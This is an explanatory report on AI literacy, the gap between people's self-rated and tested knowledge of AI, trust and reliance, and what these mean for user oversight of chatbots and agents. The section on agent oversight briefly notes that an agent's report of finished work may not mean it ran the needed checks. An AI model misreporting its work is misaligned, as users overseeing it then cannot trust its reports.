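# Public Overconfidence about AI Knowledge and What It Means for Human Oversight

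## What AI literacy, trust and user oversight mean, and how they are measured

AI literacy is the knowledge and skills that people need to understand, use and critically judge artificial intelligence (AI) systems. It has become more important in practice with chatbots, programs such as ChatGPT that answer questions in ordinary language. *Americans are using AI chatbots more than ever, but most remain skeptical*, an article in Tech Newsday, reported a survey by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, in which about half of Americans used chatbots. Some of those users ask for medical or diet advice, although AI companies warn against relying on chatbots for diagnosis or treatment. These users then have to catch bad answers themselves. Research on public overconfidence about AI compares how well people can do this with how well they think they can.

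Definitions of AI literacy differ mainly in how many parts they divide it into. *GLAT* (Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues, 2024) starts from a much-cited definition by Long and Magerko, which covers evaluating AI critically, communicating and collaborating with it, and using it as a tool at home and at work. *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy* (Markus, Carolus and Wienrich, 2025) uses six parts: understanding how AI functions, applying it, recognising whether an application runs on AI, evaluating and developing AI, ethics, and generative AI, which produces text or images. The AILit Framework, a joint project of the European Commission and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), defines AI literacy for schools and feeds into the 2029 round of PISA, the OECD's international test of fifteen-year-olds. Slides that Media and Learning (2025) published on the draft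 framework include evaluating whether to accept, revise or reject what an AI system produces, a competence very close to oversight.

### Self-reports and tests

Self-reported AI literacy is how much people say they know about AI or can do with it. The polling firm Ipsos asks adults in 30 countries whether they have a good understanding of what AI is, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* treats the answers as self-reported AI literacy. Academic questionnaires break this into narrower statements. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *How to Assess AI Literacy*, asked Taiwanese teachers how far they agreed, from 1 to 5, with items such as "I can distinguish between AI and non-AI devices." Nobody checks whether the answers are correct, so a teacher who is mistaken about what counts as AI can sincerely agree with that statement.

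Tested AI literacy is how well people score on questions or tasks that have right answers. Pew Research Center's *Test your awareness of artificial intelligence in everyday life* measures it with six questions. One asks which of four customer service features uses AI, and the correct answer is a chatbot that responds immediately, rather than a detailed FAQ page, a feedback survey or a contact form. Pew Research Center (2023) found that only three in ten US adults answered all six questions correctly.

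Recognising where AI is used is fairly easy, and other tests require more. GLAT, the 20-question test that Jin and colleagues built for university students, includes a question on how a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) generates text. The correct answer is that it predicts the next word from the words before it; the wrong answers are that it translates, fills in templates or summarises web pages. In another question, an AI tool has summarised a research paper on children's screen time and attention spans, and the student must choose what to do next: accept the summary, ask the same tool for more detail, get a second AI tool to write a summary for comparison, or check the original paper. The correct answer is to check the paper, but a student who knows this may still not do it when an essay is due the next morning. Markus and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in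 their own 51-question test, which measures knowledge, because knowledge is often only weakly related to behaviour.

Evidence so far suggests that self-ratings are a poor substitute for tests, because people who rate themselves higher barely score higher. Among 514 German-speaking adults, Markus and colleagues found a correlation of .04 between the two, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. For the Taiwanese teachers, Zhang and colleagues compared each part of the self-rating with each part of the test and found correlations between .07 and .24. *Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026) pooled three studies and found a correlation of .055, with a 95% confidence interval from −.047 to .156. The three studies came from one research programme and used versions of the same questionnaire, so the pooled figure may not hold for other populations or wordings.

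Most measures of AI literacy rely on self-report. A 2024 review found that 13 of 16 scales did, though researchers have published several new tests since. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) objects that self-report captures what people believe about their skill, not the skill itself. Verí adds that a questionnaire is the proper instrument when a researcher wants to know what people believe.

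### Three kinds of overconfidence

A correlation near zero does not show that people overrate themselves, because it could also occur if half of them guessed too high and half too low. Researchers who describe people as overconfident need to specify what they are overconfident about. *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) distinguished three kinds of overconfidence that earlier work had conflated.

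Overestimation is believing that one's score or skill is higher than it is. A student who got three questions right on a ten-question quiz but thinks he got five has overestimated his score. Overplacement is overrating oneself relative to others, as when a student believes her score was the best in the class but half the class did better. Overprecision is being too sure that a belief is accurate. Psychologists often measure it by asking for a number, such as the length of the Nile, and a range that the respondent is 90% sure contains the true figure. The ranges are far too narrow, and fewer than half contain the true figure.

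These can pull in opposite directions. On hard tasks people tend to overestimate their own scores and yet think that they did worse than everyone else; on easy tasks they underestimate their scores and think that they did better. Moore and Healy's explanation needs no vanity. After a quiz, a person has only a rough impression of how it went, so a sensible estimate mixes that impression with what she expected beforehand:

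estimated score = *w* × expected score + (1 − *w*) × impression

The weight *w* on prior expectation lies between 0 and 1, and it rises as the impression gets less reliable. Suppose a student expected 5 out of 10 on a hard quiz, and everyone, including her, got 2. If her impression of her score is accurate on average and she gives it the same weight as her expectation, she will guess 3.5, which is an overestimate. She knows even less about how the other students did, so she gives more weight to her expectation and guesses, say, 4.25 for them. She has therefore overestimated her own score while ranking herself below the class. On an easy quiz where everyone gets 8, she would guess 6.5 for herself and 5.75 for the others, underestimating her score while ranking herself above them. In AI research, a quiz full of obscure questions will therefore tend to produce overestimation, and an easy one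 will tend to hide it.

In practice, AI surveys are better placed to detect overestimation than overplacement or overprecision, but only if they include a test. A self-rating alone reveals none of the three, since a person who claims a good understanding of AI may have one. The rating and the test score must also share a scale. Agreeing "4 out of 5" with a statement does not correspond to a particular number of right answers, so the cleanest method is to ask people how many questions they think they got right and compare that with their actual score. Zhang and colleagues used a looser method. They described 43 of 288 teachers as overestimating, but they had first standardised both sets of scores, so these teachers rated themselves high and scored low relative to their colleagues. Detecting overplacement requires a question about other people. Even without a test, it shows up in a representative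 sample if more than half of the respondents put themselves above the median, because they cannot all be right. To detect overprecision, researchers have to ask how confident people are in each answer, whereas the Pew quiz, for instance, offers only the option "Not sure".

Researchers can check claims of knowledge more easily by adding an invented term to a list of real ones and asking people which they know. Saying that one knows a person, term or fact that does not exist is called overclaiming. This method detects false claims directly but does not measure how much people really know. A "yes" to an invented term can also come from acquiescence, the tendency to agree with survey statements regardless of their content, which raises ordinary self-ratings too. This is a particular problem when comparing countries, if people in some places agree more readily than people in others. The largest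 survey on trust in AI compares the International Monetary Fund's two groups of countries, advanced economies (including the United States, Germany and Japan) and emerging economies (including India, Brazil and Nigeria).

Calibration is the match between how confident someone is and how often they are right. Suppose a person answers ten questions and says she is 90% sure of each answer. If she is well calibrated, about nine will be right. If only six are, her confidence exceeds her accuracy by 30 percentage points. Ten answers is a small sample, but someone who really was right 90% of the time would get six or fewer right only about once in eighty attempts. A second person also gets six right but says he is 60% sure of each answer. He is perfectly calibrated, so although he knows no more than she does, he has a much better idea of how much to look up. Moore and Healy point out that confidence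 ratings for single questions cannot separate overestimation of one's performance from overprecision, because someone who is too sure of a single answer is doing both at once.

### Trust and reliance

Trust is willingness to depend on an AI system, and researchers usually measure it by asking people about it. Reliance is whether people accept, change or reject AI output. Trust and reliance often go together. Verí describes a three-question trust scale whose scores predicted how far people intended to rely on a system. But intentions are also self-reported, and what people do can easily differ from how much they trust a system. An accountant may trust her software but still check its figures because a mistake would lose her the client, and a student who distrusts chatbots may paste in an answer because it is late at night. Verí also warns against treating a trust score, high or low, as a sign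 of good judgement. Good judgement depends on whether trust changes with evidence about how well the system performs, and whether the person's behaviour suits the risk.

Even reliance is sometimes measured by questionnaire. On one scale in Verí's review, people report their own behaviour after solving a problem with generative AI, and their answers are sorted into reflective, cautious, thoughtless and collaborative use. This measures behaviour more directly than a general question about trust does, but it doesn't record whether the AI output was correct. When researchers know that too, they can place each decision in one of four categories, according to whether the output was correct and whether the person accepted it.

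| | The AI output is right | The AI output is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The user accepts it** | Correct acceptance | Over-reliance |
| **The user rejects it** | Under-reliance | Correct rejection |

Calibrated reliance means accepting AI output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Users may also change the output, which can fix a wrong answer or spoil a good one, so researchers then have to judge the final version.

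Both columns matter. Suppose a system gets 90 of 100 answers right. A user who accepts every answer makes ten errors, all of them over-reliance. A more sceptical user who rejects ten answers at random will, on average, reject one wrong answer and nine right ones, and still accept nine wrong ones, for a total of 18 errors. Telling people to trust AI less can therefore reduce over-reliance without bringing them closer to calibrated reliance, unless they can also tell which answers to doubt.

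### Oversight by users, professionals and regulators

User-level oversight means that the person using an AI system checks, corrects, refuses or stops it. For example, a man on blood-pressure tablets might ask a chatbot whether he can take ibuprofen for a sore back. A wrong answer may read as smoothly as a correct one. His oversight is whatever he does between reading the answer and taking the pill. He might check the leaflet, call a pharmacist, ask the chatbot for a source and open it, or decide that the answer sounds fine. The screen may also show a disclosure, a notice telling people that AI is involved, what its limits are, or whose interests shape its answers.

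The second case involves an AI agent, a system that acts through other software and can send emails, move files or make payments. A woman asks an agent to free up space on her laptop. It displays a plan to delete 400 duplicate files, with a button marked "Approve". She has to rely on the system's own description to judge an action she may be unable to undo. This takes skills that have little to do with spotting a false statement. Verí lists typical mistakes, such as giving a tool more access than the task requires, letting it carry on after the plan has changed, and treating its report that the work is finished as proof that it ran the necessary checks. In a targeted search up to August 2026, Verí found no validated test of the full set of skills an individual needs to control an agent. Without one, researchers have no standard way to compare how well people think they supervise agents with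 how well they actually do.

Trained staff oversee AI under different conditions. A hospital that uses AI to read scans can choose who reviews the results, train them, give them time to disagree with the system and audit their decisions afterwards. Under European law, according to the think tank interface, organisations must also work out which AI literacy measures suit their own personnel, systems and contexts. Regulators set rules for whole classes of systems, demand evidence from companies and can penalise them, but they do not see individual replies such as the chatbot's answer about ibuprofen.

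Nobody trains or audits a person who asks an AI system for medical advice. Users decide for themselves whether to check the answer, partly based on how well they think they can judge it. Checking takes time, so if they believe they would notice a bad answer just by reading it, calling a pharmacist seems pointless. If that belief is mistaken, the error gets through and they have no reason to suspect it. Too little confidence can also do harm, because someone who assumes the AI must know better may accept a wrong answer that they knew enough to reject. Users' knowledge of their own limits therefore matters alongside their knowledge of AI. Determining how strongly self-confidence affects checking requires experiments that record what people do when the AI's answer is wrong.

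## Four views of the problem and what each would do about it

Suppose the man with the sore back gets a wrong answer about ibuprofen, believes it and takes the pill. He may not have known that chatbots make things up, or he may have known but had no way to tell that this answer was made up. Perhaps the company behind the chatbot should never have left him to check it. Or perhaps people like him are rarer than surveys suggest. Researchers and policymakers have argued for each of these four views, and each leads to a different remedy. The views are compatible in places, and one research team contributes to two of them.

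### Teach the users

In a 47-country survey by Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), more people said they could use AI effectively than said they understood it. In *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI*, the team suggests this is probably because people can start using a chatbot without lessons. Their case for teaching starts from this mismatch. People already use AI at home and at work, and most have had no training in it. Those who report more AI literacy also report using AI more, engaging with it more critically and benefiting more from it, so the team calls literacy "a cross-cutting enabler". If literacy causes these differences, teaching would make people better overseers and also give them more of AI's benefits. That is a large part of its appeal, since warnings and forced delays inconvenience the user.

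In the full report, *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), the University of Melbourne and KPMG team writes that well-placed trust rests on accurate assessments of what AI systems can do, where they fail and what safeguards exist. The team does not treat more trust as the goal. It wants governments to invest in public AI education, and employers to build guidance into onboarding, project work and performance reviews.

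The European Commission and OECD's *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI* (2025), the draft of their framework for schools, gives the clearest account of why understanding AI should lead people to check it. A generative system produces probable text without grasping what the text means, so pupils who know this have less reason to assume that a smooth answer is correct. The draft also includes skills, such as weighing an answer against other sources, and attitudes, such as a readiness to question output, rather than relying on knowledge alone. The final version followed in June 2026. It puts more weight on metacognition (awareness and control of one's own thinking), according to Rowe (2026), in *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI*, and it teaches pupils to decide when not to use AI.

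The evidence for this view is weaker than its popularity suggests. The Melbourne survey found that literacy and critical engagement go together, but both are self-reported, and someone who overrates her knowledge of AI may also overrate how carefully she reads its answers. Enthusiasm could also explain the pattern, if people who like AI both learn more about it and get more out of it. The think tank interface found no published evidence that any AI literacy programme does what the literacy article of the EU's AI Act requires. Its analysts still favour teaching, but they want the depth of training to depend on a worker's role and tasks, and the results to be measured.

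### Give users better signals

In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), who study human-computer interaction, trace the problem to how badly people monitor their own performance when they work with AI. Someone can know that chatbots sometimes invent facts without knowing which sentence on the screen is invented. To know when to check, she needs some sign that the answer may be wrong, and AI tools take away the signs she would normally use.

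One of them is difficulty. Someone who works through a logic puzzle alone gets stuck, rereads the question and changes her mind, which warns her that she may be wrong. When the answer arrives instantly and reads well, she gets no such warning. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) links this loss to people, especially novices, accepting answers they would otherwise have verified.

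Another sign is the quality of one's own work, but a novice's essay may now read like an expert's. Koch (2026), in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, argues that people judge themselves by this polished output rather than by their understanding, which has improved much less. As a result, their confidence matches their competence less closely even as their work gets better. Koch also describes an experiment in which people's confidence in their own judgement followed the confidence an AI system expressed, and stayed high after the system was gone.

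Learning facts about AI does not restore any of these signals. In the experiments by Fernandes and colleagues, participants who reported more AI literacy judged their own performance less accurately. Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, said in Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* that AI literacy may be too technical to help people work well with these systems.

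The remedy is therefore to change the tools. The team's proposals include displays of the AI's uncertainty, prompts that make people think before they accept an answer, and a review of one's own performance after the task. The published version of their paper, as reproduced in RealKM Magazine's *AI is changing the Dunning-Kruger Effect*, adds an "explain-back" step, in which users explain an answer before they submit it. A student who can't explain the answer learns that she doesn't understand it, which she would not have learned from a lesson on language models. Koch would have users make their own prediction before they see the AI's reasoning, so that they can compare the two. None of these proposals involves telling people to trust AI less. Koch points to research in which people who overestimated their own competence rejected AI advice that they should have taken, so better self-judgement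 should reduce under-reliance too.

Two points complicate the case. Fernandes and colleagues measured AI literacy with a questionnaire, and they acknowledge that people who know little may overrate what they know. Their result may therefore describe people who claim to understand AI, whether or not they do. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports an experiment in which feedback meant to improve metacognition reduced how much people delegated to an AI assistant. However, the groups did not differ significantly in how accurately they predicted their own test scores, and on average every group guessed too low. A design may thus change what people do without improving how well they judge themselves, which is encouraging for designers but raises doubts about the theory behind the design.

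### Move the checking off the user

Both remedies so far assume that users could do the checking if they had the right help. Ben Green, who studies the use of algorithms in government, doubts this. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policy documents that call for a person to oversee algorithmic decisions, as when a judge decides whether to follow a risk score. He concluded that most research suggests people cannot reliably provide the oversight these policies require.

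If that is right, a human check can do harm. It can make a doubtful system look safe enough to adopt, so that nobody asks whether the agency should be using it at all. When the system fails, the agency and the vendor can blame the caseworker who approved its output. Green would instead put the burden of proof on the agency. Before adopting an algorithm, it would have to justify the choice in writing and show evidence that any human oversight it proposes works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not go ahead without approval. Green thinks some algorithms are too flawed to use even with a person watching, though he does not want to ban algorithms altogether or leave them to run alone.

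He has kept to this position. In 2025 he told the Financial Times that overseers often have many cases and are "on a tight schedule" (Hindi, 2025, in *Green*, a University of Michigan notice). AI agents make the time problem worse. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that agents make so many decisions in succession that human review becomes impractical, and that it makes sense to review only the critical ones. Companies also save money by employing fewer supervisors.

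*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) considers a person who reviews three hundred proposals a day. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish called someone in this position a "moral crumple zone". Like the part of a car that absorbs a crash, the reviewer absorbs responsibility for a failure that they had neither the authority nor the information to prevent. Under EU data protection law, the organisation remains accountable however many approvals the reviewer gives. The better remedy is to correct the basis for the system's proposals before they reach a reviewer. No court has yet divided responsibility between the party an agent acts for and the person who reviews its actions, so the argument about blame is still about what the law should do. *Don't blame me* (2026) offers a useful test of whether it is fair to hold overseers responsible, which is whether they know enough about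 what is happening and have the power to change it.

Green wrote about officials, though he noted that much of his analysis also applies outside government. If judges and caseworkers struggle to catch an algorithm's mistakes, ordinary users are unlikely to find it easier. But unlike a caseworker, the man with the sore back bears the consequences himself, which gives him a reason to be careful, and he knows things about his health that the chatbot's maker does not. A company could make wrong answers about drugs rarer, or block an agent from deleting files permanently, but it can't take over every check, because some depend on facts that only the user has. Evidence that users oversee AI badly also doesn't show that institutions would do it well.

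### Question the gap

The fourth view is that the other three overstate the problem. It combines an argument about measurement with one about trust, and a person can accept either without the other.

According to the measurement argument, a self-rating and a test score can disagree and both be accurate, because people who say they know about AI may mean something the test doesn't measure. A shop owner who uses a chatbot to write to suppliers may say she is good with AI, and for her purposes she may be right. Failing a question about how language models generate text would not prove her wrong, because she never claimed to know that. The Melbourne results fit this view, since respondents were more willing to say they could use AI than that they understood it. People who overrated themselves on everything would have less reason to make that distinction.

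Psychometric critics add that some patterns of overconfidence come from the statistics. The best-known pattern is the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which low performers overestimate their performance and high performers underestimate theirs. Gilles Gignac and Marcin Zajenkowski argued in 2020 that it is mostly an artefact. Chance alone can produce something like it. If everyone in a room knows equally much and expects to get 5 out of 10 on a quiz, some will be unlucky and get 3, while others will be lucky and get 7. The first group will look overconfident and the second underconfident, although nobody misjudged what they knew. Fernandes and colleagues acknowledge this criticism but cite large studies that found the effect again. Chance of this kind also can't explain why a whole group overestimates itself on average, because the average guess in the example equals the average score.

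The argument about trust concerns people in emerging economies, who report both more knowledge of AI and more trust in it. The Melbourne team, who also make the case for teaching, write that this trust is "not based on blind optimism". People in emerging economies report negative outcomes from AI much as people elsewhere do, but they also report larger benefits, which offset the risks. AI may give them information or services that are otherwise hard to get, or help them overcome barriers of language, skills and contacts. Someone who lives a day's journey from a doctor may have no medical advice except a chatbot's, so she can sensibly depend on a system that a person with a pharmacist across the street should double-check.

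Researchers in Australia base this defence on what respondents said about benefits and harms. It gives people a good reason to use AI, but does not show that they notice when AI is wrong. The University of Melbourne and KPMG themselves warn that high trust can lead to overconfidence and complacency. They also describe the lower trust in advanced economies as rational caution rather than a deficit. If both high and low trust can be reasonable, a country's level of trust is weak evidence of how well its people judge AI.

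People who doubt that the gap exists would want researchers to test the skills people actually claim to have before anyone tries to correct their confidence. A campaign to make a trusting public more suspicious of AI could lead people to reject correct answers, and it might address a problem that nobody has demonstrated.

### The questions that divide the views

Much of the disagreement comes down to five questions of fact. The table gives the answer that each view needs.

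| | Teach users | Better signals | Move the checking | Question the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Is the gap between claimed and actual knowledge real?** | Helpful, but low knowledge is enough | People must misjudge the work they do with AI | Not essential | No, or much smaller than it looks |
| **Does knowledge of AI improve judgement?** | Yes | Not by itself | Not enough to make checking reliable | Either answer will do |
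| **What does high trust reflect?** | Partly understanding, which teaching can improve | Partly fluent and confident output | Either answer will do | Real benefits and few alternatives |
| **Can users catch errors?** | Yes, once they have learned how | Yes, with the right signals | Not reliably, even with help | Well enough for what they use AI for |
| **Do notices or designs change behaviour?** | Notices should help people who understand them | Designs must; notices may not | Too little to protect people | Either answer will do |

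The first question matters less than the public argument about overconfidence suggests. People who know little about AI and admit it would still need teaching, and Green's argument would hold even if every overseer judged their own limits accurately. A finding that people do overrate themselves would mainly weaken the view that the gap is overstated, and would not settle which remedy works.

If users can't catch errors even with training and well-designed tools, then teaching and better signals both fail as safeguards. If they can with modest help, it becomes harder to justify taking the decision away from them. Users will probably catch some errors and miss others, and the share they need to catch depends on the stakes. Catching seven wrong answers in ten is good for questions about recipes but not for questions about drug doses, where a missed error could kill the user.

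## How far people overrate their knowledge of AI

Whether people know less about AI than they claim is the easiest of these questions to study. The evidence, roughly from weakest to strongest, includes gaps between people's answers to different parts of a questionnaire, answers to factual questions, responses to invented names, and studies in which the same people rate their own knowledge and take a test.

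### Gaps inside self-reports

The largest set of self-reports comes from *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a University of Melbourne and KPMG study that surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries online between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. Each country had at least 1,000 respondents, matched in most countries to the adult population by age, gender and region. Only 39% had any training in AI, and 48% reported low knowledge of it. Yet 60% said they could use AI effectively, and 55% said they could evaluate the accuracy of its responses.

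Different people may have given these seemingly contradictory answers, but some respondents must have given both. The 61% with no training and the 60% who say they can use AI effectively add up to 121%, so at least 21% of respondents must be in both groups. The groups with low knowledge and effective use add up to 108%, so at least 8% must be in both. The real overlaps are probably larger, but the totals can't show by how much.

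The contrast also depends on how the researchers classified answers. For knowledge, they asked to what extent people felt they knew about AI, felt informed about how it is used, understood when it is being used, and had the skills to use it appropriately. They counted "not at all" and "to a small extent" as low knowledge, while 31% of respondents reported moderate knowledge and 21% high knowledge. For effective use, they asked people to agree or disagree with statements, and counted even "somewhat agree" as agreement. The gap between the 52% who reported at least moderate knowledge and the 60% who said they use AI effectively is only eight percentage points.

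A wide gap would not prove anybody wrong, since people can drive well without knowing how an engine works. People's claim that they can judge the accuracy of AI output matters more for oversight, but judging accuracy also depends on knowing the subject. A nurse can spot a wrong dose in a chatbot's answer without knowing how the chatbot produced it, but she may be unable to spot errors when the same chatbot explains tax law. The survey question did not separate these two situations. People who can check an answer may still not do so. In the same survey, two in three employees said they had relied on AI output without evaluating it.

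Ipsos found a wider gap in its 2026 survey of 23,532 adults in 32 countries, where 72% claimed a good understanding of AI but only 55% said they knew which products use it. At least 17% of respondents therefore claimed a good understanding without claiming to know which products use AI. These respondents may not be overrating their knowledge. Companies don't always say whether a banking app or a washing machine uses AI, so a well-informed person could sensibly give both answers.

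People also claimed more knowledge in the Ipsos survey, where 72% agreed that they had a good understanding of AI, than in the Melbourne survey, where 52% claimed at least moderate knowledge. This 20-point difference is larger than the gap within either survey. The surveys took place in different years and covered different countries, which may partly explain it. Agreeing that one has a good understanding of AI also takes less thought than choosing between "a small extent" and "a moderate extent". Because the answers can vary this much between surveys, a gap of eight or 17 points between two questions is weak evidence that people overrate their knowledge.

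### Factual questions

Gillespie and colleagues also included a small factual check. They asked respondents whether they had used social media, facial recognition and virtual assistants, and whether each of these used AI. All three do. Although 90% of respondents used social media, 47% did not know that it relies on AI. The average across the three technologies was 36%. In the 17 countries that the team had also surveyed in late 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT, the share who did not know that social media relies on AI was 44% then and 46% two years later. Awareness had apparently not improved despite all the publicity about AI in between.

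Population totals can't show whether people who claim to know about AI overrate their knowledge. In the self-reports, 52% claimed at least moderate knowledge, while 47% were unaware that social media uses AI. Because these figures add up to 99%, the two groups might not overlap at all, although that is very unlikely. To measure overestimation, researchers have to match each person's claim with the same person's answer. The answers also depend on what people call AI. Someone may know that a video app learns from what she watches but not count it as AI, because she thinks of AI as something that talks.

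Questions about how chatbots work come closer to testing what users need to know. In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, a US think tank, and the polling firm Tavern Research put such questions to 2,301 US adults and weighted the answers to represent the country. *How do people think AI works?* (Mishra, 2026) analyses the published data. Most people (86%) knew that chatbots write and answer questions in text, but only 39% knew that AI learns to write by reading huge amounts of text. A third thought that programmers had written rules for it.

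| Answer | Share of US adults |
|---|---|
| Looking up the exact answer in a database | 45% |
| Guessing which words should come next, from patterns it has learned (correct) | 28% |
| Following a script of prewritten responses | 21% |
| Passing on an answer that a human in the background writes | 6% |

The 28% score is within the poll's margin of error (3.2 percentage points) of the 25% expected from random guessing among four options. But if everyone had guessed, the answers would have been spread about evenly. Nearly half of respondents chose the database, which suggests that many people have a definite and mistaken picture of what a chatbot does.

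For a user who has to catch errors, believing that a chatbot looks up its answers is worse than having no idea how it works. A library catalogue search either finds the book or finds nothing, so someone who thinks a chatbot works the same way has no reason to expect a fluent description of a book that doesn't exist. Mishra suspects that this misconception leads people to trust chatbots too much. That is plausible, but his analysis does not compare the trust of people who gave different answers. The misconception is also understandable, because many chatbots now search the web before they reply, and a user who watches one do so could fairly describe it as looking things up.

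The poll also asked what it means for an AI system to hallucinate. About half (51%) knew that it means making things up, while 21% thought the AI creates images in its mind and 18% thought it gets overwhelmed by too many questions. The question partly tests vocabulary, since someone may have caught a chatbot inventing a court case without knowing the word for it.

Using chatbots made little difference to most of these answers. Among regular users, 27% knew that chatbots guess the next words, about the same as everyone else, and 44% believed the database explanation. Users did slightly worse on hallucinations than people who never use chatbots (49% against 52%), though a gap that small may be chance. Frequent users did better on how AI learns to write, but using chatbots seems to have taught people very little about the two questions that bear most directly on whether to believe an answer.

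These low scores alone don't show overconfidence, because someone who ticked "database" may have been certain or may have been guessing.

### Claims to know people who do not exist

Asking about invented people avoids that problem, since every claim to know one is false. In the survey behind the Shorenstein Center's report *Are Women Being Left Out of AI?* (2026), Harvard researchers asked 5,403 US adults whether they knew various AI executives, including two who do not exist, Susan Milner and Craig Dalton. Landymore (2026), in *The Average Man Is Such a BSer About AI*, reports that 53% of men claimed to know them. Among women, 40% claimed to know each of them. For comparison, 98% of men said they knew Elon Musk and 73% Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

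The false claims also make it possible to estimate how many of the other claims are true. If half of all men will claim to know an executive who doesn't exist, some of those who claimed to know Altman must have been bluffing too. Let *k* be the share of men who really know who he is, and let *f* be the share of the remaining men who say yes anyway. The share who claim to know him, *h*, is then

*h* = *k* + (1 − *k*) × *f*

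and solving this for *k* gives

*k* = (*h* − *f*) / (1 − *f*)

With *h* = 0.73 and *f* = 0.53, *k* is 0.20 / 0.47, or about 0.43. So about 43% of men know who Altman is, and another 30% claim to but don't. The same correction only lowers the figure for Musk from 98% to 96%, because nearly all men know who he is, so few could falsely claim to.

The calculation assumes that men bluff at the same rate for every name, but the rate for Altman could be higher or lower. It could be higher because Altman has been in the news for years, so a man who couldn't say who he is may still find the name familiar and say yes more readily than he would for Craig Dalton. If 65% of the men who don't know Altman claim that they do, the share who really know him falls to 23%. The rate could be lower because all the men were asked about Milner and Dalton, including those who follow the industry and feel that they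 ought to recognise its leaders. If these men bluffed the most, the men who don't know Altman bluff less than 53% of the time. At a rate of 30%, the share who really know him rises to 61%. The 43% is therefore a rough estimate, though any bluffing puts the true share below 73%.

Not every false yes was a deliberate bluff. Some people may have confused Dalton with a real person. If that were the main explanation, people would probably have claimed to know one invented name more often than the other, but women claimed to know both equally often. Acquiescence is harder to rule out, but it would not make the self-reports more reliable, because it inflates them too.

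According to IBTimes UK's *Men More Likely to Bluff About AI Knowledge* (2026), men were more confident than women about their knowledge of AI and said they recognised more names, but the two groups differed much less in factual knowledge. This comparison doesn't show whether men were too confident or women not confident enough. The false claims suggest that men, at least, were overconfident, although 40% is also high.

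Reports of use show a similar discrepancy. In the survey, women were more likely than men to say they had never used AI, but the Shorenstein Center's desktop browsing data showed no statistically significant difference in how many men and women had ever used it. Among those who had, men spent more of their browsing time on AI tools (4.6% versus 2.9%). The desktop data exclude phone use, so we can't tell from them who was misreporting, but they are a reason not to take the survey answers at face value.

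The invented names are stronger evidence of overconfidence than any comparison of two self-reports, because they show that many people will claim knowledge they can't have. They are weaker evidence of how well these people can handle AI. The usual definitions of AI literacy don't include knowing who runs AI companies, and a man who claims to know Craig Dalton may still be good at spotting a chatbot's mistakes. People also lose nothing by claiming to know a name in a survey, and the same man might be more careful about what he thinks he knows when his health or money is at stake.

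### Self-ratings and tests from the same people

Three research teams tested people's knowledge of AI and asked them to rate it themselves. The teams studied very different groups, but all three found that people's ratings were nearly unrelated to their scores.

The most recent of these studies, *Incoming Engineering Students' GenAI Literacy* (Das, Thompson and Bego, 2026), surveyed first-year engineering students at the University of Louisville in Kentucky. It took place in the first week of an introductory course in autumn 2025 and produced 212 usable responses. The students answered 11 multiple-choice questions from GLAT, the test for university students by Jin and colleagues. They also rated themselves on ten statements, such as "I can skillfully use Generative AI tools to help me with my daily work." On average, they got 58% of the questions right. The correlation between their self-ratings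 and their scores was .07, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

This result fits the correlations that Markus and colleagues found for adults in Germany (.04) and Zhang and colleagues found for Taiwanese teachers (.07 to .24). If ratings and scores were unrelated, a person who rated herself in the top half of her group would have a 50% chance of having scored in the top half. If both measures are roughly bell-shaped, a correlation of .07 raises that chance to 52%, and even the highest figure for the teachers, .24, raises it to only 58%.

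Self-ratings may match test scores poorly because the tests are unreliable. Random error in the scores pulls correlations towards zero. This is a real concern for the engineering students, whose 11-question test had a reliability of .53, where 1 would mean perfectly consistent measurement. The standard correction divides the correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. The self-ratings had a reliability of .77, so the corrected correlation is .07 / √(.53 × .77), or about .11, which is still very low.

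The German test is much harder to dismiss, because people who did well on its 51 questions also tended to do well on questions from two other AI tests (a correlation of .58) and on a short quiz on technical computing (.42). Participants with a university degree got 31 questions right on average, against 27 for those without. The test therefore measures something real that people's self-ratings do not capture. The participants came from a paid online panel, and a fifth of them worked in or had studied computing or data science. One might expect a higher correlation between self-ratings and scores in such a mixed group, since the computing specialists scored better than the rest and had good reason to rate themselves highly.

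Markus and colleagues had expected the low correlation between self-ratings and test scores, because earlier research had found that people judge their own knowledge poorly. Before looking at the data, they had decided to treat such a result as a sign that their test worked. A sceptic could reply that the ratings and the test may measure different things.

Two of the studies broke the self-ratings down by skill, so we can see where people judge themselves best. For the teachers, the table gives the correlation between each self-rating and the most closely matching part of the test. For the students, it gives the correlation with the whole test, because the 11 questions on their test were too few to divide up.

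| What people rated themselves on | Teachers (Zhang and colleagues) | Students (Das and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding or recognising AI | .24 | .20 |
| Using AI | .10 | −.05 |
| Evaluating AI | .10 | .01 |
| Using AI ethically | .11 | .11 |

With samples of this size, each figure could easily be off by about .12, so small differences mean little. Still, both groups judged themselves most accurately on recognising or understanding AI, while their confidence in their ability to evaluate it was almost unrelated to how well they did so. Evaluation is the skill that people who oversee AI need most. It may also be the skill they get the least feedback on, because a person who misses a wrong answer usually never finds out.

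These studies also suggest who overrates themselves most. Das and colleagues split their students by how much they had used generative AI before the course. The 101 more experienced students rated themselves higher than the other 111 (.68 against .60 on a scale from 0 to 1) but answered fewer questions correctly (55% against 60%). They rated themselves significantly higher on using and evaluating AI, but not on recognising it or using it ethically.

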